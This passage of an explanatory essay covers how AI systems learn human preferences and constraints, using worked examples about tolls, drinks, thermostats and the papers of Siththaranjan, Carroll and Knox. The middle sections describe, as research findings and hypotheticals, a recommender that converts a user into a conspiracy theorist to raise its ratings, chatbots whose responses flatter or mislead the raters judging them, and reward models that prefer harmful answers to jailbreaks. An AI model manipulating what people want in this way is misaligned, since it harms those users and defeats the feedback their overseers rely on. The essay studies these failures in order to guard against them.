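Whether the program learns a ban or a penalty matters most when circumstances change. Suppose a toll road is worth 12 to a driver and the free road is worth 10, but the driver always takes the free road. Either a penalty of 3 for tolls or a ban would explain this. In another town, the toll road is worth 16 and the free road still 10. A program that learned the penalty will choose the toll road, which is right if the driver mildly dislikes tolls but wrong if their car is banned from toll roads. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that learned constraints are safer in new environments, because they still rule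 out an action where a penalty may not. They are safer only if the constraint is real and still applies. A driver who avoided tolls because they were short of money might take the toll road after a pay rise.

Even a well-founded constraint learned from one agent may not apply to another. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) finds that these methods learn the *backward reachable tube*, the set of all situations from which failure is unavoidable, rather than just the failures themselves. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 48 metres to stop, so a careful driver is never closer than that to a wall at that speed. A lorry that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 77 metres. A rule learned from the car would let the lorry get within 60 metres of the wall at the same speed, too close to stop.

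Household budgets work similarly. Someone who gets paid monthly may never let their bank balance fall below £300 halfway through the month, even though the only real constraint is the bank's limit of zero. If their employer starts paying them weekly, they may let it fall much further. The paper suggests looking for the true constraint by comparing constraints learned from systems that work differently, much like comparing homes with and without a thermostat.

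### Ratings from hot days and cold days

Companies that train chatbots often ask people which of two responses they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studied what happens when the answers depend on *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the training data. It could be who gave the rating, what they were told to look for, or what day it was.

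The usual method gives each option a score u and assumes that people choose a over b with probability e^u(a)/(e^u(a) + e^u(b)). Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there is hidden context, the method ranks options by their *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to another option, and is closely related to the voting rule of the same name.

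Suppose an assistant learns which drinks a person likes by offering them pairs of drinks, without recording the weather. Three days in five are hot. The person's first choice is always worth 10 to them, their third choice is worth 3, and their last is worth 0. The two right-hand columns show the average value of serving the same drink every day, depending on how much the person likes their second choice.

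| Drink | Rank on hot days | Rank on cold days | Comparisons won | Average value if second choice is worth 4 | Average value if second choice is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2 | 2 | 67% | 4 | 9 |
| Iced tea | 1 | 4 | 60% | 6 | 6 |
| Hot chocolate | 4 | 1 | 40% | 4 | 4 |
| Milk | 3 | 3 | 33% | 3 | 3 |

The assistant learns to rank the drinks in the order shown, which isn't the person's ranking in any weather. It would serve water every day, although water is never their first choice. If it recorded the temperature, it could always serve their favourite, which is iced tea on hot days and hot chocolate on cold ones.

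Even a system that serves only one drink all year can't learn from these comparisons which would be best. Iced tea is the best single drink if the second choice is worth 4, and water is if the second choice is worth 9, but the person makes the same choices between pairs in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value. They also found that the usual method recovers it if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. That condition may hold for careless ratings, but it doesn't hold for hot chocolate, whose value depends more on the weather than milk's does.

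The same arithmetic applies when the records mix different people. In a hypothetical example from the paper, most customers of a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts students who need the money.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced the single score for each option with a range of possible scores. For the assistant, hot chocolate should get a wide range and milk a narrow one. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the recorded features explain. A lower value suggests more hidden context.

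They tested this on a public set of chatbot ratings, half comparing two responses for helpfulness and honesty and half for harmlessness. When they trained models on each kind of rating separately, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. When they combined the ratings without labelling which was which, it fell to 0.53. A second version of the method gave lower values for every set (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so no particular value of r² shows that hidden context is present. A fall when datasets are combined is better evidence.

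The hidden instructions also affected safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues compared safe and harmful responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. The usual method, trained on the combined ratings, scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of these prompts. Their own method estimates a range of scores for each response. When they judged responses by the bottom of that range, the rate fell to 13.4% with one version of the method and 20.3% with the other. Accuracy at picking the more helpful response fell slightly, from 68.2% to about 66%.

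That improvement required a cautious rule as well as a range of scores. When the scores from the same models were averaged instead, the harmful response won more often than under the usual method, for 30.5% and 32.1% of the prompts. The cautious rule worked because responses that were helpful but harmful had a wide range of scores. The same rule would make the drinks assistant avoid both hot chocolate and iced tea. The assistant could detect that some context was missing, but not that it was the temperature.

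### Wants that the system can change

Many systems affect the people they learn from, unlike a drinks assistant, which doesn't change the weather. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. When she later asks it to forget this and order fast food, the assistant has to decide which request to follow.

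Their model adds a person's *cognitive state* to the Markov decision process. This state covers anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change which state the person is in. The model therefore doesn't require the system to distinguish whether Alice has new preferences, new beliefs about fast food or just a craving.

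In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 the first time, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100 every time after that. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each moment, its total is −100 after the first round, 0 after the second and +100 after the third. It will therefore convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead.

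Carroll and colleagues say that including Bob's state of mind in a single ranking, as the ice cream buyer's ranking includes the temperature, doesn't solve the problem. At first, Bob wants never to see conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Once he has become one, he wants always to see them, even if he stops believing them. The ice cream buyer has one ranking for all weathers, but Bob has two that order the same outcomes differently, so the system has to choose between them or combine them.

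Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for doing this. The table shows five of them.

| The wants that count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | The system converts him | It pays to create wants that are easy to satisfy |
| Those he has at the end | The system converts him | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those he has at the start | The system leaves him alone, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist it keeps him one | He can't change his mind |
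| Those he would have had without the system | The system leaves him alone | It can't help him improve on how he would have developed anyway |
| All those he could come to have, each of which must favour the system over doing nothing | The system leaves him alone | It may rule out every useful action |

Carroll and colleagues think existing systems resemble some of these rules. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time is closest to the first. The standard way of training chatbots from ratings resembles the second, because people judge a response after reading it, and by then it may have flattered or misled them. Learning a reward function once and then using it indefinitely resembles the third.

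A system that counts only what a person wants at the start can still change what that person wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he is.

Planning less far ahead has mixed effects. A system that looks only one round ahead has no reason to convert Bob, since doing so would lose it 100. But it will show people clickbait, which gets clicks now and makes them trust its recommendations less later. A system that plans further ahead would avoid clickbait but convert Bob.

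People judge the same numbers differently when the story changes, which is the strongest evidence that no formula can settle the choice. Suppose the system offers piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first lesson and loves all the later ones, and many people would think the system had done him a favour. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to identify the right rule from the structure of the problem alone.

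Their examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often real systems change what people want. But a household assistant could change what someone wants without any manipulation, since a person who gets used to a cool home may come to dislike heat more. The person's ratings would then seem to confirm that the assistant was right to keep the home cool.

### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to record the condition along with the choice. This would completely solve the problem in the drinks example, and would also help an assistant that remembers what people tell it. If the assistant stores "prefers cheap restaurants" during a hard month, it will go on suggesting them after payday. Storing "asked for cheap restaurants while short of money" gives it a reason to check again. Fitting a separate model to each person is not enough, because the same person wants different things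 on different days.

Recording conditions requires more data and intrudes on privacy. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, far more than the number of days in a year, so an assistant that learns from one person has to guess how that person would behave under most of them. Many of the most useful conditions, such as mood, health and bank balance, are also those people least want a company to record. The assistant also has to know when a recorded condition is relevant. Today's heat matters if the person wants a drink now, but if they are ordering drinks for next month, it is only an ancillary condition, which can affect what they choose but not which drinks will suit them. Recording a condition the person can't control also doesn't show how much they mind it.

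Varying prices or options helps show whether behaviour reflects preferences or constraints. For example, a relative could pay a month's fuel bill for a pensioner who keeps the living room at 15°C. If the pensioner then turns the heating up to 20°C, money was probably the reason for the cold. Earlier results on learning values from behaviour in two different environments assumed complete knowledge of how people behave in each. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends these results to limited records of behaviour and gives a method for learning from them.

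Such tests cost money or cause discomfort. Ten days in a hot home cost the heat-hating ice cream buyer from the earlier example 74 units of money. Their results can also be misleading. A pensioner who has free fuel for only a month may heat the house more than they would if fuel were always cheap, or leave the heating as it is for fear of getting used to more warmth. It would also be wrong to block a patient's access to medicine to find out how much they want it.

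Asking people what they prefer is easier, but their answers depend on how they feel and how they understand the question. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. People probably prefer the second, because the driver did the right thing. But most programs are built on the assumption that people add up the good and bad events within each clip, which would make the first better because it contains no scrape. A program that misinterprets people's answers in this way could learn that driving towards walls is better than scraping them.

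Knox and colleagues found that a model based on how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best possible ones predicted people's answers better and led to behaviour that suited them better. They tested it in a simple grid world where people could easily see which decisions were good. They also suspect that training or the design of the questions can influence whether people judge decisions or outcomes.

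People may also have a reason to answer dishonestly when a system pools their ratings. Suppose the drinks table describes a household in which 60% of the members have the hot-day ranking all year and the rest have the cold-day ranking. If they all answer honestly, water comes first with a 67% share of wins. If the iced tea drinkers claim to prefer milk to water, water's share falls to 47% and iced tea comes first with 60%.

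An assistant can instead consider several possible reward functions and choose an action that doesn't score very badly under any of them. In the thermostat example, wrongly keeping the home hot leaves the person 7.41 a day worse off, and wrongly keeping it cold leaves them 2.59 a day worse off. The assistant should therefore keep the home cold if it thinks there is more than about a 26% chance that the person minds the heat. This approach limits the harm from mistakes only if the true reward function is on the list and the assistant gives it roughly the right probability. If the list is long, doing nothing may be the only action that is acceptable under every reward function, as Carroll and colleagues found for Bob.

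Keeping both functions also lets the assistant calculate whether a question is worth the interruption. If it thinks there is an even chance that the person minds the heat, keeping the home cold makes them worse off by an average of 1.30 units a day, or about 130 over a 100-day summer. A truthful answer would prevent that loss, so the assistant should ask, "Would you rather it were warmer in here?" If the assistant can change the temperature only for the next ten minutes, the answer is worth less than a hundredth of a unit, and it should not ask.
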